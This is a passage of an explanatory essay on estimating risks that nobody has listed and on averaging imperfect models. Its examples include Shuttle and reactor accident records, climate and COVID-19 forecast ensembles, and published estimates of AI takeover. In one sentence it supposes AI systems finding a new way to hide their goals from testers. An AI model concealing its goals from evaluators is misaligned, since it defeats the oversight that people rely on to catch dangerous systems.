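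Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem, and people might survive even if AI arrived within 20 years. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving whenever at least one condition failed, its overall chance would be 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or roughly 46%, about twice the original figure. Soares's chain leaves out routes to survival just as Carlsmith's leaves out routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith estimates that his six premises all hold in 5% of futures, and the numbers above imply that Soares's three conditions all hold in 22.5%. In at least 72.5% of futures, neither set holds in full, and the two products don't measure how those futures turn out.

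## Can the probability of unforeseen possibilities be estimated?

Carlsmith's chain leaves out coups, war and gradual disempowerment, but people have described all three, so an analyst can add them. That isn't possible for a danger nobody has thought of. For example, the physicists who ruled out collider-made black holes in 1999 could not have assigned a probability to the argument that undermined their claim two years later. An analyst can at most group such dangers together as "something else" and try to estimate the probability of the whole group.

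### The catch-all hypothesis

People who revise their probabilities in the light of evidence usually rely on Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Applying the law of total probability to a list of hypotheses gives the right value for P(E), the overall chance of seeing the evidence, only if the list is complete. In a debate published in 1962 and reprinted on a statistics blog as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard objected that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

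The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed completing a list of hypotheses with a catch-all, which is true if all the others are false. But Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, and nobody can work that out for a hypothesis defined only by the others being false.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having disease A, a 35% chance of disease B and a 5% chance of something else. A blood test then gives a result that appears in 10% of people with A and 1% of people with B. The probability of "something else" falls to 0.8% if the result also appears in 1% of people with other diseases, but rises to 44% if it appears in all of them. The doctor can't look up how often the result appears in people with "something else", because that could be any of many diseases, including ones that medicine has not discovered.

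The doctor can still conclude that A is about 17 times as likely as B after the test, whatever is true of other diseases. That is enough to choose between two treatments, but not to estimate the chance that neither will work.

Engineers have the same difficulty learning from safe operation. If a new kind of machine runs for ten years without a disaster, that is evidence against any listed fault that would probably have appeared by then. But nobody can say how strongly it counts against unlisted faults, some of which might appear only when the machine is older.

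### Stanford's argument from history

Scientists often argue for an explanation by ruling out every rival they can think of. Many safety arguments have the same form, but rule out possible failures instead of rival explanations. The philosopher Kyle Stanford holds that such an argument is reliable only if people have good reason to think they have considered all the serious alternatives. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, connects this to the physicist Pierre Duhem's earlier question of whether anyone could dare to assert that no other hypothesis was imaginable.

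Stanford thinks the history of science shows that people often fail to meet this condition. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after rejecting its known rivals, and later scientists have then thought of another that explains the old evidence at least as well. Eighteenth-century astronomers, for example, had no evidence that favoured Newton's theory of gravity over Einstein's, but nobody had thought of Einstein's. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably have rivals that nobody has conceived. According to *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he thinks human minds are poorly suited to thinking of every possibility.

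Some philosophers reply that new theories usually keep the parts that made the old ones successful. Newton's theory is still accurate enough for most calculations about an asteroid, so an unconceived alternative doesn't necessarily make a prediction wrong. This is reassuring for the kinds of prediction that people have tested many times, but much less so for predictions about a new technology. Even if Stanford is right, his argument doesn't provide a probability, because nobody knows what share of today's theories will fail.

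### Counting the kinds seen once

Statisticians do have a way to put a number on the unseen in some circumstances. It goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their rule, now called the Good–Turing estimate, is

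chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases).

Suppose investigators have studied 40 accidents at factories of a certain type, and 6 causes have each appeared only once. The chance that the next accident has a new cause is about 6/40, or 15%. An analyst who used only the observed frequencies would put that chance at zero.

If we set aside each of the 40 accidents in turn and look for its cause among the other 39, we fail to find it exactly when that cause was seen only once. This happens for 6 of the 40 accidents. The rule works because the next accident is in nearly the same position as the one set aside, except that investigators will compare it with 40 accidents instead of 39.

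The estimate is rough when there are few cases. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of cases. The typical error is then about 12 percentage points for 40 cases and 2.5 points for 1,000. Even a small error can be serious for rare dangers. If the true chance is 0.01%, an estimate of 1% is only about one percentage point off but 100 times too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that no method can keep this proportional error small in general, however large the sample, without assumptions about how common the various kinds are.

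The estimate also depends on how finely the investigators divide the causes. If they use only "human error", "equipment failure" and "weather", each will probably have occurred many times, so the estimate is zero. If they describe every accident in enough detail, all 40 are unique and the estimate is 100%. A sensible compromise is to count two accidents as having the same cause if the same precaution would have prevented both.

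The rule assumes that cases are independent and that the chance of each kind stays the same, as *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) sets out. Accidents often violate both assumptions. Engineers try to remove the cause of each accident, and new equipment brings new causes.

Even when the assumptions hold, the 15% is only the chance that the next accident has a new cause, not the chance of an accident this year or of one worse than any before. For an event that has never happened, such as human extinction, the number of kinds and the number of cases are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. An analyst could count smaller AI accidents instead, but would then have to guess how often a new kind of small accident leads to a catastrophe.

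The physicist Richard Feynman used a similar idea when he investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the Shuttle's main engines, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had apparently fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant at least one surprise per 500 uses of an engine. He concluded that the engines had at least a 1 in 500 chance of causing a mission to fail, not counting known problems that engineers hadn't solved. NASA's management put the total chance at 1 in 100,000.

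Feynman could make this estimate without waiting for engines to destroy Shuttles, because engineers had run the engines for long periods and seen them fail in less disastrous ways.

### What the Shuttle estimates missed

The Shuttle flew for 30 years, long enough to compare predictions with results. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, collected many of the predictions. The table adds the two conflicting figures that Feynman reported.

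| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| Consultants, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Other consultants, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| NASA analysis, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA analysis, 1998 (unpublished) | 1 in 234 |
| Actual losses, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68 |

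Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of any loss by then would have been 0.025% under management's estimate and 22% under the engineers', so the accident was strong evidence against management's figure but only weak evidence against the engineers'.

NASA analysts later calculated what the risk had been at various stages, using a model that included the lessons of both accidents. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole program. The estimated chance of disaster on the first flight was about 1 in 12 according to Benjamin and colleagues, or 1 in 9 according to Pearlman's (2011) newspaper report, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. By 2011, the estimated chance per flight was about 1 in 90.

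These hindsight figures may be too high. If every early flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely was only 8%. NASA may have been lucky, or the analysts may have given too much weight to the two faults they knew had caused disasters.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the true risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. To estimate what that analysis would have found, they replaced the hindsight model's probabilities for the two causes of disaster, booster failure and debris strikes, with the much lower ones that analysts assigned at the end of the program. They therefore assumed that an analyst in 1986 would have considered these faults about as unlikely as they became after NASA had dealt with them.

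It also doesn't measure possibilities that nobody had thought of. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and before the loss of Columbia in 2003 that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They badly underestimated both dangers, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this by calling them "underappreciated" instead of unknown.

Launch records from other rockets suggest that surprises are most common when a design is new. Of the first five launches of each of 15 rocket systems, 28% failed, compared with about 7% of all launches in a group of 19 systems. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk analyses usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and experience have removed many early causes of failure. The American Delta rocket had few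 early surprises because its designers had already replaced the unreliable parts of its predecessor, Thor.

### How many reactor accidents count?

Nuclear reactors provide a longer record, but people disagree about how to interpret it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full risk analysis of its kind, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Benjamin and colleagues counted three such accidents in the 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate.

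They attribute the gap to what the study had left out. Poor control-room instruments let the accident at Three Mile Island develop, and operators at Chernobyl took actions that risk analysts did not model at the time. Only Fukushima came from a kind of danger that the study covered. Counting only that accident gives a rate of one in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction.

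Three accidents are not much evidence, though. If the study's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, there would still have been a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The study was also about American reactors, so its figure did not cover Chernobyl.

Analysts also count accidents differently. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counts each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately and includes smaller meltdowns in France and East Germany. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), lists several competing counts.

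| What is included | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (as one) | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Commercial reactors, smaller meltdowns, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The same, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Some early and experimental reactors as well | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| US commercial reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

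Raju is right that each damaged reactor at Fukushima should count toward the average rate, because each one also contributes its years of operation to the total. But one tsunami damaged all three, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence about whether a prediction was wrong.

Raju compared the record with figures for three new reactor designs, which ranged from 1 in 10 million to 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. Even at the highest of these rates, the world should have had about 0.01 core-damage accidents by the end of 2012. He calculated a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate was 1 in 10 million or lower. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, nobody should take that number literally, because Raju's own model is far more likely than that to be flawed. But the conclusion that the true rate was higher doesn't depend on it, because the six or eight accidents on record are hundreds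 of times the expected 0.01.

The discrepancy's implications for the new designs are less clear, because all the accidents happened in older reactors. Siu and colleagues object that worldwide averages treat all reactors as alike and ignore the changes that followed each accident. Raju replies that his result holds even under generous assumptions about how fast safety has improved. After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting analyzed past core melts and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used.

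The US accident record is compatible with US risk estimates. Siu and colleagues found a typical estimate of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year for current US plants. At that rate, there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island alone is weak evidence that the estimates are too low.

As with the Shuttle, analysts could have imagined most of what they missed. According to the US National Academies, Japanese risk assessments before Fukushima covered only events inside the plant, so they left out tsunamis, even though the coast has had many. Raju also points out that the tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

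Siu and colleagues describe how analysts have extended their lists of accident causes. Analysts began to model fires in detail after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. A French study in 1990 found that the risk while a reactor is shut down, which most earlier analyses had ignored, could sometimes be comparable to the risk at full power. Experts had also overestimated how often the listed causes would occur, so more data on those causes would have lowered the risk estimates even though the lists were still missing important dangers.

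### When someone discovers a new possibility

Bayes' theorem can be used to update on evidence about possibilities people have already considered, but not to respond to a new possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes keeping the ratios between the old possibilities the same. Suppose an investigator gives one cause of a crash a 60% probability and another 40%, then learns of a third and gives it 20%. The rule reduces the first two to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. It doesn't determine how much probability the third should get.

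If the estimate includes a catch-all category, a new possibility can take its probability from that category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors had previously covered with "some other cause". If the investigator had started with 54% and 36% for the two known causes and 10% for "something else", the third cause might take 6% from "something else" and leave the other two unchanged.

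In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson reject Karni and Vierø's rule as a general principle and defend a more restricted one. In an invented example of what can go wrong, two engines fail on the same day, and an investigator who can think of only sabotage and coincidence gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. A colleague then suggests contaminated fuel, which the investigator judges slightly more likely than sabotage. The new probabilities are 45% for sabotage, 5% for coincidence and 50% for contaminated fuel.

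The ratio of sabotage to coincidence is still 9:1, as the rule requires. But the investigator could have described the original possibilities as "someone did this deliberately" and "nobody did this deliberately". The ratio between those has changed from 9:1 to 9:11, because contaminated fuel is a new way for the second description to be true. The rule's result therefore depends on how people describe what they already believed. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, suggests that people first work out how their old possibilities fit into the new set, and only then assign probabilities.

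The same problem arises in risk estimates. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 5% chance and no catastrophe 95%, then discovers a new route to catastrophe and gives it 2%. Karni and Vierø's rule lowers the chance of takeover to 4.9% and raises the total risk to 6.9%. That may be reasonable if the two routes are unrelated. But if the discovery is a new way for AI systems to hide their goals from testers, it should probably raise the chance of takeover too.

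Someone who had kept 2% for unlisted catastrophes could instead move that 2% to the new route, leaving the total at 7%. If the total goes up every time someone thinks of another route, the amount kept for unlisted ones was probably too small.

### Does a decision imply a number?

American nuclear regulators typically don't assign a probability to what Siu and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". There is a good case for this, because analysts have no data on dangers nobody has thought of, and adding an invented number to a careful calculation can make the total look better supported than it is.

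Benjamin and colleagues reply that leaving these dangers out amounts to assuming they are small compared with the known ones. For example, suppose a space agency will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew and calculates a 1 in 150 chance from the known risks. If it approves the flight, it acts as though the unlisted risks add less than 1 in 300. An agency that thought the unlisted risks were as large as the known ones would have to refuse the flight, because the total would be 1 in 75.

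The reply is right that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, but the decision implies only a limit on the probability. The agency would make the same choice whether it put the unlisted risks at 1 in 400 or 1 in a million. People's choices also depend on more than probability, such as whether the crew has agreed to the risk. Sometimes one option, such as flying without a crew first, makes sense for a wide range of probabilities.

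The limit can be compared with experience where similar systems have a long record. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that unknown and underappreciated risks have ranged from about one to about ten times the size of the known risks, and that four times is typical of complex systems with little or no operating history. These figures include risks that people knew about but underestimated, so unforeseen risks alone must account for less.

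These ratios don't transfer to estimates of AI catastrophe. Adding four times the known risk would raise Carlsmith's original estimate from 5% to 25%, but his high-end estimate from about 40% to an impossible 200%. The ratios also come from machines that failed many times while engineers counted the failures and fixed their causes, which humanity could not do after its own extinction.

A limit can still be useful without such a record. Suppose someone accepts 5% for the listed route and thinks an expensive precaution is worthwhile only if the total risk is above 10%. If they reject the precaution, they must believe that everything outside the listed route adds no more than five percentage points. They might reasonably believe this, since unforeseen safeguards could also make the 5% too high, but they would have to defend it by judgment because there is no count of past cases.

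## Does averaging several models protect against a wrong model?

An analyst who isn't sure which model is right can run several and combine the results, as climate scientists and epidemiologists routinely do, hoping that the errors will partly cancel. This works well when the models make different mistakes, but much less well when they share them.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging, the standard method in statistics, applies Bayes' theorem to whole models. Suppose two engineers disagree about how often a new valve fails a pressure test. Under model A the chance of failure is 10% per test, and under model B it is 30%. The valve then fails 3 of its first 20 tests.

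1. The analyst gives each model a prior weight, the probability that it is the true one before any tests. Here that is 50% each.
2. The analyst works out each model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under that model. For 3 failures and 17 passes in the order they happened, it is 0.1³ × 0.9¹⁷ = 0.000167 under A and 0.3³ × 0.7¹⁷ = 0.000063 under B.
3. Multiplying each prior weight by the marginal likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives the posterior weights: 72.6% for A and 27.4% for B.
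4. The prediction for the next test is the weighted average, 72.6% × 10% + 27.4% × 30%, or 15.5%.

For any number of models M₁ to M_K, the last step is

P(X | data) = P(X | M₁, data) × P(M₁ | data) + … + P(X | M_K, data) × P(M_K | data).

This is the law of total probability, with "model 1 is true", "model 2 is true" and so on as the cases.

Most models contain unknown numbers that the analyst has to estimate. The marginal likelihood is then an average over all the values that seemed possible beforehand, so the weights depend on choices that hardly matter otherwise. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a number that the data place somewhere between −1 and 1. If the analyst began with a vague belief that it was within about 10 of zero, widening that range to 100 or 1,000 leaves the estimate almost the same.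 But it reduces the model's posterior probability by a factor of roughly 10 or 100, because the average then gives more weight to values that turned out to be wrong.

### When none of the models is true

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true, because the law of total probability requires cases that cover every possibility. Statisticians call this the closed case. In the open case, the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down, perhaps because it is too complicated or nobody has the expertise. Any attempt to model the economy, the climate or the arrival of advanced AI is an open case.

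Suppose the valve fails 15% of the time, so both engineers are wrong. The table shows the weights if the valve fails in exactly 15% of the tests.

| Tests | Failures | Weight on model A | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 72.6% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 15 | 99.2% | 10.2% |
| 200 | 30 | 99.99% | 10.0% |

The prediction gets worse as the data accumulate. It was close to the truth after 20 tests only because the analyst was still unsure which model to believe. Every further batch of tests favours A slightly, since 10% fits a 15% failure rate better than 30% does, and these small advantages multiply. After 200 tests the analyst is almost certain of A, whose estimate of the failure rate is a third too low.

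Yao and colleagues show the same collapse with eight candidate models. The data follow a bell-shaped curve centred on 3.4, and the candidates are curves of the same shape centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. With enough data, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on the curve centred on 3.

Bayesian model averaging can also perform poorly in the closed case, where the true model is on the list. In another of their simulations, almost every other method found the true model once there were enough data, but Bayesian model averaging did not, because of the starting beliefs (priors) about the models' parameters.

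### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend a different method for the open case, called stacking, which chooses the weights that would have given the best predictions. The analyst sets aside one observation at a time, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability pₖ(yᵢ) that model k then gives to the missing observation yᵢ. The weights are the ones that maximize

log[w₁p₁(y₁) + … + w_K p_K(y₁)] + … + log[w₁p₁(yₙ) + … + w_K p_K(yₙ)],

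where no weight can be negative and the weights add up to 1. The logarithm heavily penalizes a mixture that gave a low probability to something that happened.

For the valve, with 15 failures in 100 tests, the best weights are 75% for A and 25% for B. The mixture then predicts a failure rate of exactly 15%, and it continues to do so however many more tests follow at that rate. The 75% is A's share in the best mixture, not the probability that A is true, because A is false.

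Stacking also handles duplicate models better than Bayesian model averaging does. Suppose a third engineer submits another copy of model B, and the analyst gives each of the three models a prior weight of one-third. After the original 20 tests, Bayesian model averaging gives A a weight of 57% instead of 72.6%, and the predicted failure rate rises from 15.5% to 18.6% with no new evidence about the valve. Stacking would split B's weight between the two copies and predict the same failure rate as it did without the duplicate.

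However, stacking needs plenty of data. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and they say the scores it relies on tend to be unreliable when there are fewer than about five observations per model parameter. Stacking also can't produce a prediction outside the range of the models it combines. If the valve failed 40% of its tests, the best weights would be 0% for A and 100% for B, and the prediction would still be 30%.

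They would prefer to build one larger model that includes all the candidates as special cases, instead of averaging. This is easy for the valve, because an analyst can let the failure rate be any number and estimate it from the tests. It may be impossible for a climate model with a million lines of code or an argument about the future of AI.

### Climate models that share code

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research groups around the world use their climate models to simulate the same emissions scenarios. Its sixth round, CMIP6, included more than 60 named models. For years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, mostly gave every model the same weight, which climate scientists call "model democracy".

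A set of sixty climate models provides fewer than sixty independent estimates. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues explain in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS) for regional applications* that research groups often submit several versions of one model under different names, and that new groups often start from someone else's code. Agreement between models makes a result more credible only if the models reached it in different ways, because copies of one model just repeat its result.

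*Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma et al., 2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models and found that models in the same family often behave alike. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the three largest families supplied about 70% of the models in CMIP6, up from 52% in the previous round. Giving each family a fixed share of the weight lowered the average climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, by about 0.25°C. Merrifield and colleagues defined families by the models' output and counted each family once, which lowered the median by 0.43°C.

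Models with a common ancestor don't always share the same errors, though. The two largest families in CMIP6, with 17 and 14 models, have a wide spread of climate sensitivities centred near the overall average, so reducing their weight barely changes the result. But the six models descended from one built at Britain's Hadley Centre all have similar feedbacks and high sensitivities. An analyst therefore has to look at how models behave as well as where their code came from.

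According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. The IPCC considered the temperature record, evidence about past climates and the physics of individual processes, and concluded that the true value was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C. It stopped relying on the plain average of the models and published projections with 0.2°C to 0.7°C less warming in 2100 than that average, depending on the scenario. For a middling emissions scenario, *GCMagicc v1* (2026) lists the plain ensemble's median warming as 3.09°C (range 2.25°C to 4.07°C) and the IPCC's assessment as 2.7°C (range 2.1°C to 3.5°C).

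*Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) urged other researchers to make a similar correction. Its simplest method is to drop any model whose short-term response to carbon dioxide is outside the IPCC's likely range, which removes about 40% of the models. It recommends keeping the hot models for studying worst cases, because the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is still more than 5%. But treating the share of hot models as a probability would put that chance at 18%. The number of models that give a result depends on who built models and whose code they used, so it is not an estimate of how likely the result is.

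Another approach gives a model more weight if it matches observations and less if it resembles other models. Early versions of one such scheme used the same variables for both tests. As models improved, they all came closer to reality and therefore to one another, so the scheme might have penalized them for being accurate. The current version uses separate sets of variables to test accuracy and independence.

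*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) weighted 37 models by how well each one's relation between emissions and warming matched observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024. The highest weight was 11%, and seven models got almost no weight. The resulting median projection for 2100 was 2.67°C, compared with 2.39°C using the IPCC's estimate of the relation between emissions and warming.

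These weights are still spread across more than one model, perhaps only because the record is short. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, a model's weight is proportional to 1/σ⁹, where σ is the typical size of its errors and 9 is the number of years. A model whose errors are 10% larger than another's gets about 42% as much weight. With 90 years of data and errors of the same size, it would get about one 5,000th as much. They also grouped the models by name rather than ancestry, so close relatives such as CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM count separately.

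Jiang and colleagues say that their weighting gives more warming than the unweighted models do, whereas the IPCC's corrections, which also used observed temperatures, gave less. The difference may be partly because the nine years Jiang and colleagues chose end with two exceptionally hot ones. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on how present-day observations should constrain projections in general, and that a model's rank can change a lot depending on which variable is tested. So equal weights are still used, despite growing evidence against them.

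### What epidemic forecasters learned from being scored

Epidemic forecasters find out within weeks whether they were right, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts began collecting COVID-19 forecasts from many teams and combining them into an ensemble.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks. The ensemble was the most accurate. Its error was 61% of the error of a naive baseline that assumed next week's deaths would equal last week's. The best single model was almost as good, at 63%, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline, and the worst had more than three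 times the baseline's error.

The ensemble ranked in the top half of the models for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, but it ranked first less often than any other model. Averaging here mainly protected against choosing a bad model. *Learning from the past*, a paper on another forecasting method, reports a similar result: the European hub's ensemble beat 84% of the models' forecasts for cases and 92% for deaths.

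A few models are enough to get most of this benefit. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) built ensembles of every size from past influenza and COVID-19 forecasts. Every ensemble of more than three models beat the baseline. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average accuracy by only 2% but reduced the spread between better and worse ensembles by 56.5%.

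In the same study, an ensemble of the models with the best individual records beat a random selection of the same size 63% of the time. The group that had performed best together beat one 88% of the time. A mediocre model can improve an ensemble if it tends to be wrong when the others are right.

It is harder to improve on treating all the models equally by giving some of them more weight. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, using three seasons of forecasts of US hospital admissions for influenza. The table gives the error of several methods relative to the simple median of all the forecasts, which the CDC uses.

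| Method, national forecasts | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median weighted by the last 6 weeks' accuracy | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean weighted by the last 2 weeks' accuracy | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Naive baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |

In every season some weighted ensemble beat the simple median, but not always the same one. The weighted mean that was best in 2024–25 had been much worse than the naive baseline two years earlier. Frutos and colleagues suggest that weights based on past accuracy fail when the best models change during a season, and they conclude that the simple median may be the safer choice for now. These forecasters had new results every week, which is far more evidence than anyone has for weighting models of a unique event.

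### The effective number of models

Averaging doesn't remove an error that the models share. Cramer and colleagues found that most of the COVID-19 models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling.

A simple formula shows how much correlation matters. Suppose that n models have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The variance of the average model's error is then

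σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

If the models were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. So the effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models whose average would be equally good, is

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
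| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the correlation between models is r, the effective number of independent models can't exceed 1/r, however many are averaged. With a correlation of 0.3, the first ten models are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and the next ninety add only 0.6.

The last row comes from a study of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares the probabilities of "yes" that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers. Three companies built these models, but the correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of models with that correlation.) Averaging them would reduce the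 typical random error by only about 8%.

The models may have seen some of the answers during training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation hardly changed.

But part of the 0.77 correlation comes from luck that no forecaster could have predicted, so it doesn't show that the models made the same mistakes to that degree. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who give a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin have made no mistake, yet their errors are perfectly correlated, because both are off by 50 percentage points in the same direction on every toss. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but those come from an earlier study and may not be comparable.

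In another respect, the formula makes the three models look better than they are, because a correlation ignores any error that is the same on average for every question. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their average was 11 points too high, and adding more models with the same tendency would not correct this.

Based on Spiro's figures, the average of the three models would have had an estimated Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of about 0.15. The best single model scored 0.161, and the human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.084. Averaging the models would have helped a little, but using the human forecast would have helped much more. These models are now long out of date, and newer ones may have different correlations, so anyone who plans to average several would need to measure the correlation again.

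### Averaging estimates of AI catastrophe

Estimates of AI catastrophe have all these problems and no useful results to score them against. The only relevant outcome so far is that no catastrophe has happened. Almost every model gave that outcome a high probability, and any forecaster still alive would have observed it regardless of which model was right. Stacking therefore has no data for setting weights, and Bayesian model averaging returns roughly the prior weights. Whoever does the averaging has to choose the weights by judgment.

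A forecaster can also average many numbers while using only one model. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest (also posted online under the name Froolow), kept Carlsmith's chain of steps and varied the probability of each step to allow for people's uncertainty about it. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and Bates concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3%. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about the steps covers several orders of magnitude, because a few very high values can raise the mean far above the typical result.

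That describes the spread fairly, but people who have to act can't ignore the high values. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. The risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.6%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention without knowing which figure is right should use 8.6%.

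Whichever summary is better, the analysis can't test the model's structure, because every combination of numbers that Bates tried goes through the same steps. Bates carefully worked out the uncertainty, but only within one model.

Combining the estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers has the same limitation, because Carlsmith asked them all for probabilities on the same premises. They had also read the same report, so their errors are probably correlated.

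Averaging over different structures is less common, but *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes an attempt. People who discussed the model with its developers thought that Carlsmith's structure was biased toward optimism because it treats survival as disjunctive, so humanity survives if any one of the premises is false. The opposite structure treats survival as conjunctive, so humanity survives only if several things all go right. They advised balancing the two structures rather than replacing the optimistic one with the pessimistic one.

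They also recommended weighting the model's own result and outside evidence equally. The outside evidence included market interest rates, which they thought pointed to a lower risk, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilizations. They thought the paradox was some evidence that civilizations destroy themselves, but that it did not fit well with an AI takeover, since an AI that replaced its makers might itself be visible.

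The choice of weights can matter more than anything inside the models. Carlsmith's chain gives a 5% risk, and the chain of three conditions for survival that Soares used as an illustration gives 77.5%, though the two don't cover exactly the same event. With equal weights, the average is 41%. If Soares's chain gets 20% of the weight, the average is about 20%, and if it gets 5%, the average is below 9%. Most people would struggle to say whether 5% or 20% was the better weight, so the average can look more precise than it is.

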